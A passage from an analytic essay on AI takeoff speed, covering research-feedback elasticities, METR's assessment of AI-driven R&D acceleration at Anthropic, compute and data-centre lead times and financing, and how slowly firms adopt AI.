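An elasticity of 1 removes the cap, but compute still slows progress because only the labour part of research grows. Ho and Whitfill (2025) roughly estimate this effect in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, giving compute a weight of about two-thirds. They use annual growth rates of 1.3 for research compute, 0.85 for research labour and 1.1 for software (in natural logarithms, so 1.1 means a tripling). Total research input then grows at (⅔ × 1.3) + (⅓ × 0.85) = 1.15, which makes λ/β about 1.1/1.15, or 0.96.

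If the number of chips is fixed, only the one-third weight on labour counts, so 0.96 falls to 0.32. The feedback would then be about a third as strong as an explosion requires.

This conflicts with Davidson's view that, at an elasticity of 1, returns to software research are "comfortably good enough". Part of the disagreement is about how much past progress to credit to researchers and how much to growth in experiment compute. Crediting researchers with all of it gives a return of 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3, and makes an explosion look likely, but an explosion no longer looks likely once compute growth gets its share. Companies spend so much on compute that giving it no credit is hard to defend.

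Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists that includes Whitfill and Wu, take a different approach. They look for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if human staff, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. This happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

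Each number is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Researchers can use this method without knowing the exact formula that combines people, AI and chips. They only need to measure how much more research gets done when AI improves. A shortage of experiment compute would lower that elasticity.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They measure the effect of algorithms on AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms (one unit in natural logarithms) raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that 6.5-point gain must increase research effort 2.7-fold, or about 15% per point.

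The best available comparison suggests that each extra point raises staff productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain compounded over 16 points gives the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Labour is also only part of research, so total research effort grows by less than staff productivity does.

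A loop below the threshold still amplifies progress. At 9% a point, the product of the three numbers is about 0.56. Suppose extra hiring leads to algorithms that are 10% better. The resulting AI contributes enough research for another 5.6%, then 3.1%, and so on, until the gains run out at a total of about 23%, more than double the original improvement. If the product were above 1, each round would be bigger than the one before.

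The conclusion that the loop is below 1 is quite sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms, including everything done after pretraining, become ten times as efficient each year instead of three. Putting that figure and some other reported productivity gains into their formula gives:

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Loop strength if efficiency triples each year | Loop strength if it grows tenfold |
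| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The figures 1.4 and 2 are the ends of the range in a METR survey of technical workers. If both inputs take their highest values, the loop is already self-sustaining, but that combination assumes the staff's own estimates are accurate.

The technologist Ramez Naam estimated in September 2026 that the loop was five to ten times too weak. The formula gives a similar shortfall, about seven times (1/0.14), for a productivity gain of 1.4 times and a yearly tripling of efficiency. His estimate is reasonable for someone who distrusts surveys of AI companies' staff. But each further improvement in AI seems to have a larger effect than the last, so an average since early 2025 will tend to understate the loop's present strength.

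Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could start and then stop. AI will probably be better at improving some parts of an AI system than others. If two processes each use half of the compute and AI reduces one's use to almost nothing, the system becomes about twice as efficient, but it can't improve much further unless the other process improves too. Some improvements also have natural limits. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast on that chip. A few months of rapid progress would therefore be weak evidence that progress will keep accelerating.

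### What METR found inside Anthropic

Until late 2026, almost all of this argument rested on models and on what companies chose to publish. METR then studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the findings at length, lists what METR could examine, including test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees.

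Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, measured on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking other evidence into account, METR judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

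METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had played a large role in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated AI's share at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty.

METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent significant further progress over the next 12 months.

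That is the most direct evidence so far against the objection, because adding AI labour should have had little effect on progress if the chip shortage were already severe. According to Zvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

But METR is not confident about the bottlenecks. Its understanding of them changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail. The public can't check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly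 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving other companies a road map.

The measured acceleration may also be too high. The index covers tasks with easily verified answers, where AI tends to improve fastest, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But further automation could speed up progress more than METR allowed for. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the review also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.

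More importantly, the assessment did not test the situation in the objection, where a million AI researchers have only the chips Anthropic has now. METR ruled out a faster *increase* in training compute, but Anthropic's stock of chips was not fixed, and people still directed the research, with AI mostly assisting them. The finding shows only that AI can speed up research while compute grows at its usual rate.

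### How much faster are the researchers working?

If researchers' productivity has risen much more than the pace of progress, something other than labour must be holding progress back. But nobody knows how productive they are. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

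Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers even the earlier fourfold figure very unlikely. Taken literally, the figure means that Anthropic would do equally well if its technical staff lost all AI assistance but could each do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding.

Another approach is to infer productivity gains from people's output. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. METR's *Notes* summarise an argument by METR researcher Thomas Kwa that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

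Code output carries some information. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and need code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, they could at most double their other work, so they could use only twice as much code. An eightfold increase means they have found uses for extra code, perhaps by testing ideas they would once have had to choose between on paper. If code and other work contribute equally and have an elasticity of substitution of 1, eight times the code with the same amount of other work raises output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

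The argument's weak point is its assumption that the extra code is worth having. One reader replied that AI lets a team test more product ideas at lower cost, but the team finds good ones about as often as before. Companies may also now merge code that nobody would have bothered to write when coding was expensive. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. A gain of around two- or threefold in individual productivity seems believable, but this evidence can't rule out a smaller one.

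None of these figures determines the elasticity between labour and compute. Even if AI had increased research labour 12-fold, the formula with equal weights would predict 1.8 times the research output at an elasticity of 0.5, 2.6 times at 0.71 and 3.5 times at 1. The measured speed-up is consistent with all three predictions. Hardware growth also contributes part of the overall progress, and that part did not speed up. If hardware growth used to contribute half, doubling the overall pace means that everything else now progresses three times as fast, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes 1.6 to 5.

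Companies could find out much more by experiment. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and comparing their results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone adds little, compute is already a tight constraint.

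For a takeoff lasting about three years, the cap doesn't need to be very high. In the median run of Davidson's model, software improves about 15 times as fast one year before full automation as it did ten years before. A cap of 6 on today's chips would rule out that speedup if compute stopped growing, but the cap rises in proportion to experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a cap of 6 becomes about 20 after one year and 65 after two, although harder problems would use up part of the increase. So the shortage of experiment compute is a serious obstacle to an explosion within months on existing hardware, but a much smaller one to Davidson's forecast, provided companies can keep adding chips that quickly.

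## How quickly can chips, power and data centres be built and paid for?

A company can ease a shortage of experiment compute by adding chips, as long as it can keep adding them at close to the recent growth rate of 3.3x a year. This requires money, land, electricity and factories, which all take time to secure. The lead time is the time from deciding to build computing capacity to having a product that uses it. If lead times are long compared with takeoff, new hardware will arrive too late to make takeoff much faster.

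### From a decision to a working model

Lake Mariner is one of five data-centre projects under way for Anthropic. It will supply 378 megawatts (MW) to computing hardware, a bit over a third of the output of a large nuclear power plant.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders provided much of the money in early 2026. At Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% interest. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the finished buildings for ten years and supply the computing to Anthropic. Its rent will repay the lenders, and Google has agreed to cover part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

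That loan pays for only a small part of a working data centre. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt (GW), of which $30 billion is for computing hardware. At that price, Lake Mariner would cost about $17 billion, including $11 billion for hardware.

TeraWulf also brought a site with permits and access to power, which can take the longest to get from scratch. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Companies can shorten the wait by building where power is plentiful. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of Texas, which has abundant natural gas and less red tape. Many countries have much less power to spare. Data centres drawing 30 GW would take up about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of Britain's.

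A separate company borrowed $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chips arrive in batches, and the company expects to draw the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year.

GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the large sites in Epoch AI's records take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. By default, Epoch AI allows 150 days between finishing a building's roof and switching on the computers, to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network.

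Lake Mariner already had computing power equivalent to 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, before Anthropic announced its plan. It had the equivalent of 110,000 at the end of May 2026, and Epoch AI expected it to reach 470,000 by the end of March 2027, 16 months after the announcement. That lead time is about normal for Anthropic, which, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

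Training a model takes much less time than building the data centre. Running 470,000 H100s at 30% of their peak speed for two months would provide about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, an amount the whole site could provide in about eight days. Anthropic also needs chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers, so it is unlikely to devote a whole site to one training run for long.

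### Do bigger projects take longer?

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that lead times would slow the growth of compute. It expected investors to be too unsure of the returns to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They would instead pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, wait for the resulting product, see how much money it made, and then decide about the next one. Each expansion would also take longer than the last, because it would run into a slower kind of constraint:

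| What the company has to do | Size of investment | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

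The factory upgrade takes two years mainly because the machines, most of which come from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Engineers then have to install them and reduce the share of defective chips.

Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year, so a tenfold increase would normally take 2.9 years. Suppose the first tenfold step takes one year longer than that, and the second takes two years longer because lead times have lengthened again:

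| Value of OpenAI's compute | At a steady 2.2-fold a year | With longer lead times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $15 billion | Mid-2025 | Mid-2025 |
| $150 billion | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
| $1.5 trillion | Spring 2031 | Spring 2034 |

Annual growth falls from 2.2-fold to 1.8-fold in the first step and to 1.6-fold in the second. On this calculation, OpenAI's compute passes $1 trillion in 2033. Epoch AI's own extrapolation delays a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035, so it must include more delay than this simple version of the rule. Epoch AI also said the true effect might be only half as large, which would put the $1.5 trillion in late 2032.

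There are some reasons to doubt the rule. Elon Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. SynMax, a data vendor, finds that the median build is five months shorter than in older planning models and that large sites don't take longer than small ones. A vendor's blog is weak evidence, and its figures cover only projects that have started construction, but the finding fits how companies now expand. Anthropic and Fluidstack are using several developers in several power markets at once, so they don't have to wait for one developer to finish five sites in turn.

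A three-year takeoff would leave time to build many data centres, but not to plan, build and start up a new advanced chip factory. Almost all of the chips would therefore have to come from factories that already existed or were under construction when takeoff began.

### Compute growth in 2026

So far the slowdown hasn't happened. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives these figures for OpenAI at the end of each year:

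| Year | Power capacity | Equivalent number of H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million |

OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That growth is faster than the 2.2-fold rate, which Epoch AI had expected to fall. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW of capacity each by the end of 2026. Because newer chips do more computation per watt, that would mean roughly another fourfold increase in computing power.

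The largest single sites have also grown quickly. From August 2024 to June 2026, the record for computing capacity at one data centre doubled every seven months, a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had found that the capacity of the leading machines doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5-fold a year. The two studies measure slightly different things, so the speed-up may not be real, but there is no sign of a slowdown.

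Builders have also roughly kept to their schedules. In 2025, the developer of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, planned to reach 1.2 GW in 2026, two years after starting construction. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the site at 824 MW of computing hardware in early November. Cooling and other losses can raise this by up to about 40% at peak, to around 1.15 GW. Quartz (2026) reported in May that five sites should reach a gigawatt during the year. Counting power the same way, at least three had done so by November.

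The supply of chips has grown more easily than some modellers assumed. With *GATE*'s default settings, doubling the stock of chips within a year makes new chips ten times as expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, and the price of renting chips then rose by about 30% in early 2026. A rental price isn't a purchase price, but *GATE* still seems to exaggerate how hard it is to expand the stock at its current scale.

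Growth in the largest data centres may slow in 2027, judging by current plans. In June, Epoch AI projected that the Colossus 2 site would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026, and that no site would clearly beat it until October 2027. The largest site it listed for January 2028 would have the equivalent of 3.7 million. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6.5 million by then, but the listed projects imply a doubling time of about ten months. Epoch AI lists only projects that have started construction, so a company could still fill the gap by building a new site very quickly. Companies can also spread a training run over several sites, so single-site records matter less than total capacity.

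### Can the leading companies keep growing faster than everyone else?

OpenAI and Anthropic can grow so fast partly because they started with a small share of the world's AI chips, about 15–20% between them at the end of 2025. The five AI developers with the most compute probably had less than half. The other chips ran services such as recommendation algorithms, image generators and smaller companies' models.

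Suppose the two leaders have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year, while the total triples. Their share reaches 40% after about two and a half years and roughly 80% after five. If other large developers are growing just as fast, the spare chips run out sooner. After that, the leaders' compute can grow only as fast as total production.

To keep quadrupling at that point, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, even allowing for better chips. Spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030 and $16 trillion in 2031, which is more than a tenth of current world output. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI had started to make the economy grow dramatically faster.

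This is a strong argument because it doesn't depend on any particular shortage. It implies that compute can probably keep growing at its recent rate until about the end of the decade, but not for long afterwards unless AI has transformed the economy by then. Progress could continue after that growth slows, because a constant level of spending still adds chips every year, the chips keep getting better, and researchers can keep improving their algorithms.

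METR's simple model, which predicts 99% automation of AI research in late 2032, assumes that compute keeps growing at its current rate until then. A slowdown from around 2029 would make the predicted date later. It would have much less effect on forecasts in which takeoff starts in 2027 or 2028.

### Who pays

Growth in compute needs money from customers, or from investors who expect there to be customers later. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop in which better AI earns more revenue, the revenue buys more training compute, and the compute produces better AI. In the simplest version, in which compute grows in proportion to revenue, the loop accelerates by itself if the product of two elasticities is greater than 1:

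effect of better AI on revenue × effect of training compute on AI > 1

If 1% more compute improves AI by 0.2%, and a 1% improvement in AI raises revenue by 3%, then 1% more compute raises revenue by only 0.6%, which is too little to sustain a loop in which revenue buys more compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect loops that run through the whole economy to be slower than the loop in which AI improves its own algorithms. The revenue loop also works for a single company, and it clearly has for Anthropic, whose revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later.

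According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand there will be. They lose money if they buy too much and customers if they buy too little.

Anthropic bought too little computing in 2026 and had to get another $5 billion of it through short-term contracts in the third quarter, at a much higher price than under its long-term deals. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on these contracts. The loss also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the quarter is better evidence of a chip shortage than of an unprofitable business.

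The same filing, from November, disclosed $895.4 billion in spending commitments, most of it for compute and infrastructure. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that about $70 billion is due within a year and another $378 billion between then and the end of 2030. The $70 billion is roughly equal to Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, and the $378 billion averages about $116 billion a year.

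So Anthropic's revenue has to grow by about 70% to match those later payments, before it spends anything on staff. This is quite possible, since revenue grew 47% in the third quarter. But that was down from 144% in the second quarter, and a company that misjudged demand on this scale would be in serious trouble.

These commitments are enormous, but nobody has yet promised enough money to keep compute growing at its recent rate for four more years. If Anthropic's spending started at $70 billion a year and grew 2.2-fold annually, it would total about $1.3 trillion over four years, about three times what the company has committed to spend by the end of 2030. Anthropic will surely sign more contracts, and it already expects to spend at least another $145 billion on chips from Google and AMD.

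Investors have been more willing to pay than Epoch AI's lead-time argument assumed. Anthropic's initial public offering in November raised a record $81 billion. A private sale raised another $26 billion, leaving the company with about $230 billion in cash, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). That covers about half of what it has to pay by the end of 2030.

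Lenders have been willing too. In the $34.5 billion chip deal, the chip designer Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest, and investors also lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee at 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. This seems right for companies with fast-growing revenue, but the lenders in this deal wanted a supplier with a longer record to take most of the risk, and only a few suppliers are rich enough to do that.

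The Information describes capital, not compute, as the main bottleneck. It cites a McKinsey projection that demand for data centres could reach 156 GW by 2030. Building that much capacity would cost about $7 trillion at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have paid for most of the expansion so far, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that together they were on course to spend more on equipment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. They can borrow to cover the difference for a while, but not if it doubles every year.

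Investors could also change their minds. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) notes that the Nasdaq share index had fallen more than 11% since early October, partly because of worries about an AI bubble. Anthropic warns in its filing that some of its contracted capacity may not become available if its partners can't raise money to buy the chips. A fall in share prices could therefore delay takeoff by a year or two without any change in what AI can do, and the compute-centric models have no real way to represent this.

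### When software gets ahead of the hardware

If AI starts improving its own algorithms quickly, developers might know how to build a system before they have enough chips to run it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this case. In the model, AI's research ability starts at 0 and has a limit of 1 under current methods, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Progress amplifies itself under nearly the same condition that Cunningham and colleagues derived for self-sustaining acceleration.

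In one scenario, self-amplification is weak and temporary, and the software reaches AGI after 12.9 years and superintelligence 11.8 years later. Burtsev then adds a hardware limit. *Physical headroom* is the computing capacity available when the software reaches AGI, divided by the capacity AGI requires. Superintelligence requires 100 times as much capacity as AGI, and available capacity grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, or about 28% annually.

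With a headroom of 2, there is twice as much capacity as AGI needs, so AGI arrives on time. Superintelligence needs 50 times as much as is available at that point, and capacity takes ln(50)/0.25 = 15.6 years to grow that much. The software is ready after 11.8 years, so developers have to wait another 3.8 years before they can use it. The same calculation gives the delays for Burtsev's other two cases:

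| Physical headroom | Delay to AGI | Delay to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | None | None |
| 2 | None | 3.8 years |
| 0.75 | 1.2 years | 7.7 years |

The limit matters far more when software improves quickly. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software goes from AGI to superintelligence in less than half a year. With a headroom of 2, hardware would still take 15.6 years to catch up, so nearly all of the software's speed would be wasted.

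But these numbers are illustrations, as Burtsev says, and growth of 28% a year is very slow by recent standards. If capacity tripled every year, as it did in 2025, a fiftyfold increase would take 3.6 years. The slow scenario would then have no delay, and the fast one would have a delay of about three years. Capacity is unlikely to triple for that long, given what it would cost, so the true delay in a fast takeoff probably lies between three years and the delay at 28% growth. The hundredfold requirement is also a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If superintelligence needed only twice as much compute as AGI, a headroom of 2 would be enough to avoid any delay.

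### What a software-only explosion would avoid

Supporters of a software-only intelligence explosion reply that better algorithms can take the place of chips that nobody has built yet.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much room is left for progress from better algorithms, better chips and more chips. A human brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime of learning. Forethought guessed that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. If each operation in GPT-6 were as useful as one in the brain, matching the brain's efficiency would cut training compute by five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds four to ten more because people spend little of their lives studying and because evolution is unlikely to have found the best learning algorithm. The total is nine to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of about 12. Better chip technology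 could add about six more, and building more chips could add another five using the energy available on Earth.

Twelve orders of magnitude is three times Davidson's best guess for the whole effective FLOP gap. But the estimate is very rough, and some of the improvement has probably already happened. Most of 2026's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the same reasoning would leave only about two orders of magnitude between them and the brain, for a total of about nine. That is still plenty of room, but it describes how much improvement is physically possible rather than how much AI researchers could find in a year or two with a fixed supply of chips for experiments.

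If software can improve that fast, lead times don't count against forecasts in which AI goes from automating AI research to far surpassing people within months. A data centre started during those months wouldn't be ready in time to make a difference, but in these forecasts the progress comes from better software on chips that are already running.

Davidson's three-year forecast relies partly on chips improving quickly. A year before full automation, the median simulation has software efficiency doubling every 0.2 years and FLOP per dollar doubling every 0.3 years, so cheaper computing provides about 40% of their combined growth. Improving chips that fast would mean putting several new designs into production in a year, but the machines for a factory upgrade take more than a year to arrive. The Full Takeoff Model includes some delay between designing a chip and making it, but this part of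 the forecast still looks too fast. If computing stopped getting cheaper in the final stretch and software kept its pace, that stretch would take about two-thirds longer. In practice, software would slow down too, because there would be fewer chips for experiments.

A software-only explosion is a weaker defence of forecasts of a fast impact takeoff. *GATE* excludes such an explosion by design, and its economic growth comes from running huge numbers of digital workers, which takes chips and electricity. More efficient software would let each chip run more of these workers, so a large enough improvement could make up for slow construction. But the 23% growth that *GATE* forecasts by default for 2027 would require the hardware almost immediately, and most of the chips that will be running in 2027 are already on order.

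## How long does it take for capable AI to be put to use?

More chips raise output only if someone uses the AI running on them. Davidson's model and *GATE* assume that this happens immediately. The best-known argument against that assumption is in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy about as much as electricity did, but over decades, and they reject fast-takeoff scenarios.

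In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities keep improving rapidly. The relevant evidence for or against their view is therefore how long people and organisations take to use what AI can already do, rather than whether a new model is a disappointment or a breakthrough.

### From a new method to a changed economy

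Narayanan and Kapoor divide this process into four stages. Narayanan's slides, which share the essay's title, list a way to measure each stage and the things that slow it down:

| Stage | What happens | How to measure it | What slows it down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
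| Innovation | Companies build products, such as an AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain | Poor reliability and the last details of a product |
| Early adoption | People start using the products, for example to make simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Organisations, business models and laws change | Economic indicators | Reorganisation, laws and norms |

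Compute-centric models cover invention in detail and the other three stages much less. Benchmarks have the same limitation. AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

Adaptation usually takes the longest. The technology publisher O'Reilly gives the example of factories, which originally ran on steam from one central power plant. Early attempts to electrify them brought little advantage. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own small motor, which let them lay out the factory to suit the work instead of the power source.

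### What holds firms back

An AI can be good at a task on average and still make too many mistakes to work alone. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the AI gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes the whole job correctly only 36% of the time. At 99% per step this rises to 82%, and at 99.9% to 98%. Until the AI is that reliable, a person has to check its work, and checking can take almost as long as doing the job.

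Finding out how reliable an AI is can also be difficult. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a tool meant to warn doctors early about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool was easy to install because it came with the record software many hospitals already had. When researchers gave it only data from before patients received tests or treatment, it did no better than chance. It had probably been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

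Liability makes people cautious even when the AI is usually right. A doctor who follows bad advice from a chatbot may face a malpractice claim, while much of the benefit of faster work goes to the hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which most American doctors reported using AI, but many used it for tasks like transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Fortune's *AI adoption at scale is hard* (2025) reports a similar problem in companies, where many AI projects stall because managers add AI to existing work without deciding who is accountable for its errors.

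Integration takes time because an AI needs access to a firm's data and software, and someone has to know what to do with the AI. Willison (2026) quotes Will Larson, of the company Imprint, as saying that adoption requires knowledge of the problem, experience with AI tools and ordinary IT work. At a start-up, one or two people may be able to cover all three, but in a large company three departments have to cooperate.

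Even a well-integrated AI may speed up a part of the job that wasn't limiting output. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) cites studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If AI made coding instant and nothing else changed, developers who spent 9% of their time on it would get about 10% more done, and those who spent 61% would get about 2.6 times as much done. The rest of the job is deciding what to build, checking that it works and taking responsibility for it.

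Users also have to learn what a new tool is good for. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. But this obstacle was easy to remove. Use of reasoning rose sharply after GPT-5 automatically switched to longer reasoning when needed, so users didn't have to learn when to select it.

Regulation is harder to speed up. Regulators who want to know how a medical AI system affects five-year survival have to wait five years, however capable the system is. Changing the rules is slow too, because many parties have to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

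### How fast is AI spreading?

Capable AI has been put to use very fast, measured by the number of users. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. In some countries more than half the population used it, though the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

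Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a model overnight without changing how they work. Narayanan's slides cite an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If AI makes people 25% more productive during those hours, it raises overall labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%.

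Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals have. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* analyses a US Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026, in which 18% of firms used AI for at least one business function. Larger firms were more likely to use AI, so the firms that used it accounted for 32% of employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50–60% used it. But 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three functions or fewer.

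The survey also found that the overall share would probably reach 22% within six months. At that pace, AI would take about ten more years to reach every firm. This estimate is rough because adoption of a new technology usually speeds up before it levels off, and some firms may never need AI.

Software development is much further ahead. Orosz (2026), who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, reported in June that nearly all software engineers used AI coding tools. This was about four years after GitHub put Copilot, the first widely used tool, on general sale in June 2022. Later changes have been faster. The newsletter's *Slow down to speed up* describes how much engineers' work changed in the six months after more capable agents appeared around November 2025. It also found that individual engineers had become more productive but their teams had not, as one would expect if coding wasn't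 the main bottleneck.

Anthropic's revenue is the best evidence that customers can adopt AI quickly when they want to. As the last section noted, it rose about twelvefold in a year, to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Because this is money customers paid, it excludes people who only tried a free product.

Revenue of $17 billion a quarter is $68 billion a year, less than 1% of the $10 trillion a year that Davidson associates with AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, it would reach $10 trillion a year in a little over three years. This is not a forecast, because growth is already slowing, but a decades-long transition would require growth to slow a great deal from its present rate.

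### What has happened to jobs?

Evidence from layoffs favours slow adoption. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none said it was. By late May 2026, only one company had named AI as a cause, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers affected. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives, in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI but only 2% had made them because of AI they were using.

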